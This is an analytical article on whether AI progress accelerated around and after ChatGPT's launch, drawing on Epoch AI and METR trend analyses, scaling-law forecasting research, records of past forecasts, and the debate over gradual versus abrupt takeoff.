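Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The fit was best with that point at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two statistics that penalise the more complicated model. Two lines scored better on both. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, two lines scored better 90% of the time on one statistic and about 80% on the other.

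The size and date of the change are less certain than its existence. The 90% interval is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit better than two lines. If it did, progress would have been speeding up all along, and April 2024 would have no special significance.

The best estimate puts the change 16 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the earliest date in the interval is three and a half months after it, so the change probably didn't start with ChatGPT. The analysis can't rule out another change in early 2022, because the data begin in December 2021 and it assumed no break near either end of them.

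Progress was also very uneven over the period that averaged 8.3 points a year. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the record rose by just 1.5 points in almost 13 months. Then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro raised it by five points in about six weeks. Part of the speed-up in 2024 may therefore have been a recovery from an unusually slow year. That slow year was also the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, when the public was paying far more attention to language models than before.

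### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, many of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long people take, regardless of how fast the model works. If a model finishes nearly all one-minute tasks, half of the ten-minute ones and hardly any that take an hour, its horizon is ten minutes.

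The table gives some of METR's results, as Epoch AI reproduces them.

| Model | Release date | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2 seconds | 0–8 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4–15 seconds |
| GPT-3.5, a later version | September 2023 | 36 seconds | 14–59 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5–9.7 minutes |
| o1, from OpenAI | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18–84 minutes |
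| GPT-5, from OpenAI | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1–4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–20 hours |

METR originally estimated that models' time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, GPT-3's horizon of nine seconds should have grown to about 4.2 minutes by the time GPT-4 came out 33.5 months later. GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, which put it less than three months ahead of the trend. METR fitted the trend partly to these two models, so the match is not independent evidence, but there is no sign of a large break between them.

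GPT-3.5 is harder to place on the trend, because the version METR tested came out in September 2023, long after the first GPT-3.5 model. If the first model was equally good, its time horizon was below the 76 seconds that the trend predicts for March 2022. GPT-4 would then look like a jump, with a horizon about ten months ahead of what one would expect from GPT-3.5. So there may have been a small jump in March 2023, but not with the model that ChatGPT introduced to the public.

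These data can't properly test whether GPT-3 was ahead of trend either. The rise from two seconds for GPT-2 to nine for GPT-3 is about two doublings, or 13 months of progress in less than seven months. But there is no earlier trend to compare this with, and the uncertainty interval for GPT-2 includes zero. GPT-3's clearest jump was in training compute, which was about two years ahead of a trend of fivefold yearly growth.

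Time horizons did grow faster later on. METR's first report suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but this was based on only six models. According to the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a later update confirmed the change, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's analysis found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. Both estimates put the change well after ChatGPT's release.

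### The role of reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of progress to find out what kind of change this was. One curve was a single straight line, another was a line with at most one bend, and a third used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five were smooth curves that get steeper over time, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a definite date.

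A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict later data badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these measures best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the smooth curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

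The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning tasks. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. The benchmark also covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so it might have missed a change.

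Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration. In the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power for each answer. The dates also don't match perfectly, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the bend in Epoch AI's earlier analysis. The method probably explains some of this gap. It fits the scores with two lines that have to meet, so if scores jump suddenly, the steeper line has to start before the jump to reach the higher scores after it.

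There was a jump of some kind, but it was small by AI Impacts' standard. In December 2024, the full o1 model scored ten points above the record set in May. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 14 months instead of seven.

The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that tasks without such checks may not have improved as quickly. Essays and jokes, which impressed many of ChatGPT's first users, have no correct answer to check against. The best-measured speed-up came more than a year after the public saw a leap, and mostly in different kinds of work from those that had impressed early users.

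### A later speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR's staff study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

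METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

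The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading.

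Much also depends on models the public can't use. Three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out the argument that progress stepped up once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. He had always been sceptical of that argument, though he thinks someone who saw only the public models could make it.

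The choice of starting period also matters. One of the main reasons METR gave for why it might be overestimating the acceleration is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if a company gained 10 points a year when 13 would have been normal, and now gains 19, its pace is 1.9 times what it was but only about 1.5 times normal. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, around the date of Epoch AI's bend, so its result is not just a second measurement of the 2024 speed-up. But one can't multiply the two to get a fourfold speed-up for the whole field, because METR studied a single company on that company's own index.

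METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

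Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should, and members of its team disagreed about how to interpret the data. The 80% figure is therefore much harder to assess than the 1.9 figure, which comes from a known method.

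METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models, and it was willing to contradict the company. In August, Anthropic said its models were still below the early-warning threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold.

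Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day the assessment came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

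On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, though it was uncertain about this. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said the next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. The filing therefore shows what Anthropic expects, but adds no new measurement of how fast its models have improved.

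### What a point is worth

All the claims about the ECI assume that a point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. But an ECI point is not a natural unit like a metre or a second. Epoch AI calls the scale abstract and sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An earlier version of the method used a scale on which leading models gained about 0.6 units a year.

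The later rate remains 1.85 times the earlier one if every score is multiplied by the same number or has the same number added to it, but stretching one part of the scale more than another changes that ratio. For example, a new index could double with every eight ECI points. A line of models that gained a steady eight ECI points a year would then double its score on the new index every year, and its progress would appear to accelerate constantly.

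One reason to choose Epoch AI's scale over another is that, on any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. This is a sensible convention, but equal changes in the odds may not be equally hard to achieve or equally useful. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-70B got 70% on GSM8K, and GPT-4, nine points higher on Epoch AI's scale, got 92%. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4 got 1% and o1, 15 points higher, got 73%. The scores alone don't show which pair of models is further apart in practice.

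METR's time horizon has a natural unit, but it raises the same difficulty. Suppose again that the GPT-3.5 of March 2022 had a horizon of 36 seconds. The horizon then grew by 27 seconds in the roughly 22 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reaching GPT-4's 5.4 minutes would have taken another 19 years if the horizon had kept growing by the same number of seconds each year, but just under three years if it had kept doubling at the same rate. OpenAI released GPT-4 one year after GPT-3.5, so whether it counts as a modest jump or a very large one depends mainly on which kind of growth an analyst treats as the old trend. Doubling is the better choice because it fits the horizons from 2019 to 2025 far more closely than a fixed yearly gain.

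## What the episode implies for forecasting AI progress

A forecaster also has to choose which trend to extend, and the years around ChatGPT's launch suggest four rules for doing so. These rules are easy to state in hindsight, so they need testing on later evidence, preferably on predictions that people wrote down before they knew the result.

### Extrapolate compute and loss

The most obvious forecasting rule is to extend the trends in training compute and loss, because both have been much more regular than anything users can see. OpenAI relied on this kind of extrapolation for GPT-4 because repeating such a large training run to find the best settings would have cost too much.

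As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the company trained smaller models with the same methods, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = a × C^b + c

C is the compute, and c is the loss that remains however much compute a model gets. Since b is negative, the other term shrinks as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

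OpenAI also predicted a more practical measure, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. In models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over the problems, fell as a power of compute. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and multiplying compute by some factor halves that logarithm. The new pass rate is the square root of the old one, or 22%. Multiplying compute by the same factor again raises it to 47%.

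Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't predict when models will start to solve a problem that the small ones never solve.

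Some results went against the trend. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was worth making when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have got even the direction of change wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes no advance prediction of its most famous result, GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam. GPT-3.5 scored 213. The 40% increase was enough to move from about the 10th percentile of human candidates to about the 90th, because most candidates score between 213 and 298. A steady rise in a model's score can therefore look like a leap when people compare it with a human ranking.

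The rule predicted loss very well. But OpenAI controlled how it trained every model in the comparison, and it published the predictions and results in the same report, so outsiders have to trust its account of when it made the predictions. Outsiders are also much less able to make such forecasts themselves, because the report withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data.

### Expect larger errors when converting loss into test scores

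Few people care about loss itself, so a useful forecast has to convert it into something like a test score. The error in the predicted score is likely to be much larger than the error in the predicted loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the source of this error on multiple-choice tests.

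A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, so even the right answer to a question may get only a few per cent. The usual score depends only on which of the listed options gets the most. An invented example shows what can go wrong:

| Probability | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong option B | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong options C and D, each | 0.5% | 0.5% |
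| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of option B, a wrong answer, rose even more. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options. In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew, but the correlation was very weak.

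"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured, for five families of models, how much each step in scoring multiple-choice answers weakens the link between compute and performance. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability closely followed compute for about 90% of questions (a correlation above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match). That share fell to 40% after the right answer was compared with the other options, and fell further when each answer was marked right or wrong. The Brier score smooths out some apparent jumps, but it did not restore the link with compute. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the errors on individual questions don't reliably cancel out.

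*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, rose suddenly, showed no trend, or even fell as models improved. The pattern also depended on experimental details. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of experiments and followed a clean trend in another. The paper leaves open the possibility that better techniques will make more tasks predictable.

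Some newer methods do considerably better. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss. Their formula was much like the one OpenAI used for HumanEval. They fitted it to small runs and used it to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about two percentage points, though it was 5.6 points on the maths problems of GSM8K. When compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 14 months to grow by a factor of 6.7.

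These researchers trained all their models in much the same way. They fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, so this method, like OpenAI's, works only after the ability has appeared.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for earlier signs by measuring how well models predicted each token of an expert's worked solution, since a model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right steps. On six difficult benchmarks, this method ranked 18 models with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. They also predicted a model's later accuracy from early in its training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of other methods. But forecasting the results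 of a training run already under way is easier than forecasting a model that nobody has designed yet.

For outsiders, the most relevant question may be how good a model with a given amount of compute could be. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from thousands of models to estimate, for each amount of compute, the score that only the best 2% exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the estimate from one period still held for models released in the next few months. On maths, newer models kept beating the estimate at the same compute, particularly in the earliest comparison. The paper tested its estimates only at amounts of compute that developers had already used, not for larger models.

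Most of these methods assume that the next models will resemble the last ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, similarly reports that loss tracks ability well as long as the training data stay the same. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested ways of predicting newer models' abilities half a year ahead. One method, in which judges compared models in pairs, underestimated how good the reasoning models of early 2025 would be at maths.

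### An example of an S-shaped curve

A forecaster with only a few early test scores can avoid a common mistake by working with odds instead of percentages. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Suppose a model scores 2% on a new benchmark and the odds of success multiply by 2.5 each year. The table compares the resulting scores with a straight line fitted to the first three.

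| Year | Score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 11% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 24% | 15% |
| 5 | 44% | 19.5% |
| 6 | 67% | 24% |

In year 3 the line appears to fit well, with no error above one percentage point. By year 6 it is 43 points too low, although the growth rate of the odds has not increased. A straight line through years 4 to 6 errs in the other direction, predicting 88% for year 7 and an impossible 110% for year 8, while the curve reaches 83% and 93%.

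A forecast from a curve is still imprecise, because the growth factor has to be estimated from very small scores. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 2% could easily score 1% or 3%. If the year 3 score is still 11%, a year 1 score of 3% implies that the odds double each year, which gives a forecast of 50% for year 6. A year 1 score of 1% implies that the odds grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, which gives a forecast of 84%.

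Real benchmarks don't have to follow such a curve. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, OpenAI's o3 reasoning model raised the record from 2% to 24% when it was announced in December 2024, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 15. Over the whole of 2025 the odds only roughly doubled, and the record reached 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The odds on the MATH benchmark also rose unevenly, 13-fold by June 2022, when Minerva was released, and 2.3-fold in the following year. In both cases a new way of training or using models caused the big step, and a curve fitted to earlier scores would have missed it.

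### Compare systems by how they work

ChatGPT surprised people who compared it with voice assistants because both answered requests. Forecasters should instead compare systems that work in the same way, even if they look like different products. In 2021, GPT-3 was a better guide to the next two years of AI progress than a smart speaker.

The later arrival of reasoning models is a good test of this rule. They look much like earlier models in a chat window, but developers train them differently, and Epoch AI predicted several measures of progress best when it gave them a separate trend line. The judges that underestimated reasoning models' maths ability had learned from older models that worked differently, which is the mistake the rule warns against.

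The rule is harder to apply in advance. Developers change something in nearly every model, and a forecaster who treated each change as a new kind of system would have no trend left to extend. Yet some changes within the same type of network matter, as when extra training and majority voting made a very large difference for Minerva. Forecasters also had no trend for reasoning models until a few of them existed. They can use the rule to decide when to stop trusting an old trend, but not to find a new one.

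### Allow for models that nobody outside has seen

Forecasters usually start from the best published result, but a company may already have a better model, as OpenAI did before ChatGPT's launch. So forecasters should allow for unreleased models and treat even the current level of ability as uncertain.

A survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict AI's progress by the end of 2025, shows how quickly that progress can overtake forecasts. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 about halfway through. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) compared the answers given before and after the announcement. Less than a month after the survey opened, o3's reported score of 24% on FrontierMath had already passed the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement.

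The starting points were out of date in other ways too. The organisers told survey participants that the best score on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, was 35%. They did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The revenue figure they gave for OpenAI was also several months old.

The same thing happened when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon, this time measured as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time instead of 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. METR had evaluated it in March, so most of the progress the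 experts expected over eight months had happened before the survey opened.

Forecasters can give unreleased models too much weight. Assuming that secret models exist can justify almost any forecast, and a company's internal model may be expensive, unreliable or no better than the public one. Announcements such as o3's at least give forecasters some idea of how large the gap between internal and public models can be.

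### How forecasts have done since 2024

The AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, gives mixed evidence on whether forecasters kept underestimating AI after the surprises of 2022. Its benchmarks included OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer; SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems; and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts.

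| Measure | When people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

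The median FrontierMath forecast looks excellent, but it includes answers from people who already knew about o3. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters guessed too high, arguing that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the scores down. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark more than the models' abilities.

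The errors were larger outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and the out-of-date starting point explains only part of that. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, and many people expected it to double or triple, but even tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion. Public concern was less than a third of the forecast level. These forecasters underestimated revenue even though they were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities, with half expecting machines to match people at every task by 2030.

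The AI Futures Project made a more ambitious forecast in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, though most of the events it described were on schedule. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by someone involved in the grading, put revenue even further ahead of the prediction.

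The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, because 7 of the 15 were about compute, which mostly grew as expected. The group also graded its own work, though it published the calculations. And a scenario is not quite a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained that he and his co-authors had wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing.

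Some individuals were much too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and judges it mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of that year, but it did not. He used the term to mean a program that could prove theorems with a computer as well as he could.

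The Forecasting Research Institute's experts erred in the other direction. They expected the time horizon to increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's original estimate, but the later data pointed to a faster rate. Their longer-term forecast was even slower, with the median expert giving a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from April 2026, it would have reached eight hours in September 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they can't have simply extended either trend.

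The median expert on the same panel gave artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the panel's median date was 2050. The definition requires an AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. No result so far can show whether 2050 is too early or too late.

### Will AI's effects arrive gradually?

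The argument over whether AI's effects will be gradual or abrupt predates ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended the gradual view in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This is gradual only compared with the abrupt view, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double.

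Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the economy in a year, someone will build a slightly worse one. The worse one would still be extremely valuable, so companies would already be using it and investing heavily in improving it. With so many people working on it, he thought a sudden jump past all the intermediate stages was unlikely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed with Christiano in written exchanges in 2021. He objected that smooth curves such as loss don't show which abilities will appear, or when. People can always find a smooth curve after a surprising event, he argued, but that curve may not have helped them foresee what mattered. He also thought regulation and slow-moving institutions might keep AI's effect on the economy small until AI was too powerful for them to hold back. In that case,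 the gradual economic warning Christiano expected might never come.

The two men recorded one disagreement that has since been settled. Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's view, since he had thought it at least twice as likely, but one such result is weak evidence. It also doesn't show a jump, because a Google DeepMind system had come within a point of a gold medal the year before.

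ChatGPT's launch partly supports both arguments. The measurements fit Christiano's picture quite well, since OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models and the top scores show no enormous jump at the end of 2022. But Yudkowsky's objection describes what people experienced. Although the loss curves were public by 2020, most people, including many specialists, were still astonished by what the models could do. Steady measured progress can surprise people because few of them follow the measurements, and even those who do can't easily predict abilities from them.

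The episode does not show that much more powerful AI will arrive as smoothly. Yudkowsky's main concern is AI that improves AI, which played little part in 2022. METR's study suggests that it may now be speeding up research at Anthropic, and *AI 2027* describes AI advancing from automated programming to superintelligence within a year. Christiano's prediction about world output also remains untested, because output has not come close to doubling in four years.

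### Capability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus on adoption. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between better AI methods, products that use those methods, people's decisions to adopt the products, and the changes that organisations must make to benefit from them. Methods can improve in months, but changes to laws, habits and workplaces may take decades. They compare AI with electricity. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit until owners rearranged the whole factory, which took many years.

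On this view, even a sudden rise in ability would affect most work gradually, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Much of the evidence from 2025 fits this view. The AI Futures Project judged that AI agents that could order food or manage a spreadsheet had struggled to find many users, as its scenario predicted. It also cites a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Later tools may well help more, but the ones in the experiment already had impressive benchmark scores.

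ChatGPT's rapid growth is harder to reconcile with slow adoption, though Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that trying a chatbot is easy and that user counts don't measure how much of people's work has changed. Revenue is a stronger objection, because customers don't usually keep paying for something they hardly use. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. It makes an exception for revenue, which grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than either group had expected.

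A forecast should specify whether it is about AI's capabilities or its actual use. "AI will be able to do this job in 2028" and "AI will be doing this job in 2028" can have very different probabilities, and a benchmark score is direct evidence only for the first.

### The objection from hindsight

One objection to drawing lessons from ChatGPT is that people look back at the growth in compute because language models succeeded. If the models had disappointed, people would now cite the same curves as an example of costly enthusiasm. A fair test has to include technologies that improved steadily without an early leap.

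Self-driving cars took longer to reach the public than Google predicted, even though the underlying technology improved steadily. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Sensors, computers and image recognition all got better, and the cars drove millions of miles. But Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

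The reliability each product needs helps explain why chatbots became useful much earlier than driverless cars. In an invented example, a car needs human help once every 10 miles, and this distance doubles every year. After ten years the car can travel about 10,000 miles without help. If a driverless service requires 500,000 miles, the company has to wait until the 16th year to launch it, so customers see nothing for years despite rapid progress. A chatbot can be useful with far lower reliability because a bad answer often wastes only a minute of the user's time.

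Besides extrapolating trends in the inputs, a forecaster has to ask how reliable a system must be before people can use it, and what happens when it fails. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have underrated how much the answers differ between fields, since they expected too much progress in robotics and too little in language.

A forecaster in 2012 could have correctly predicted the fall in speech recognition word error rates and still have been wrong about what people would be able to ask voice assistants in 2017.
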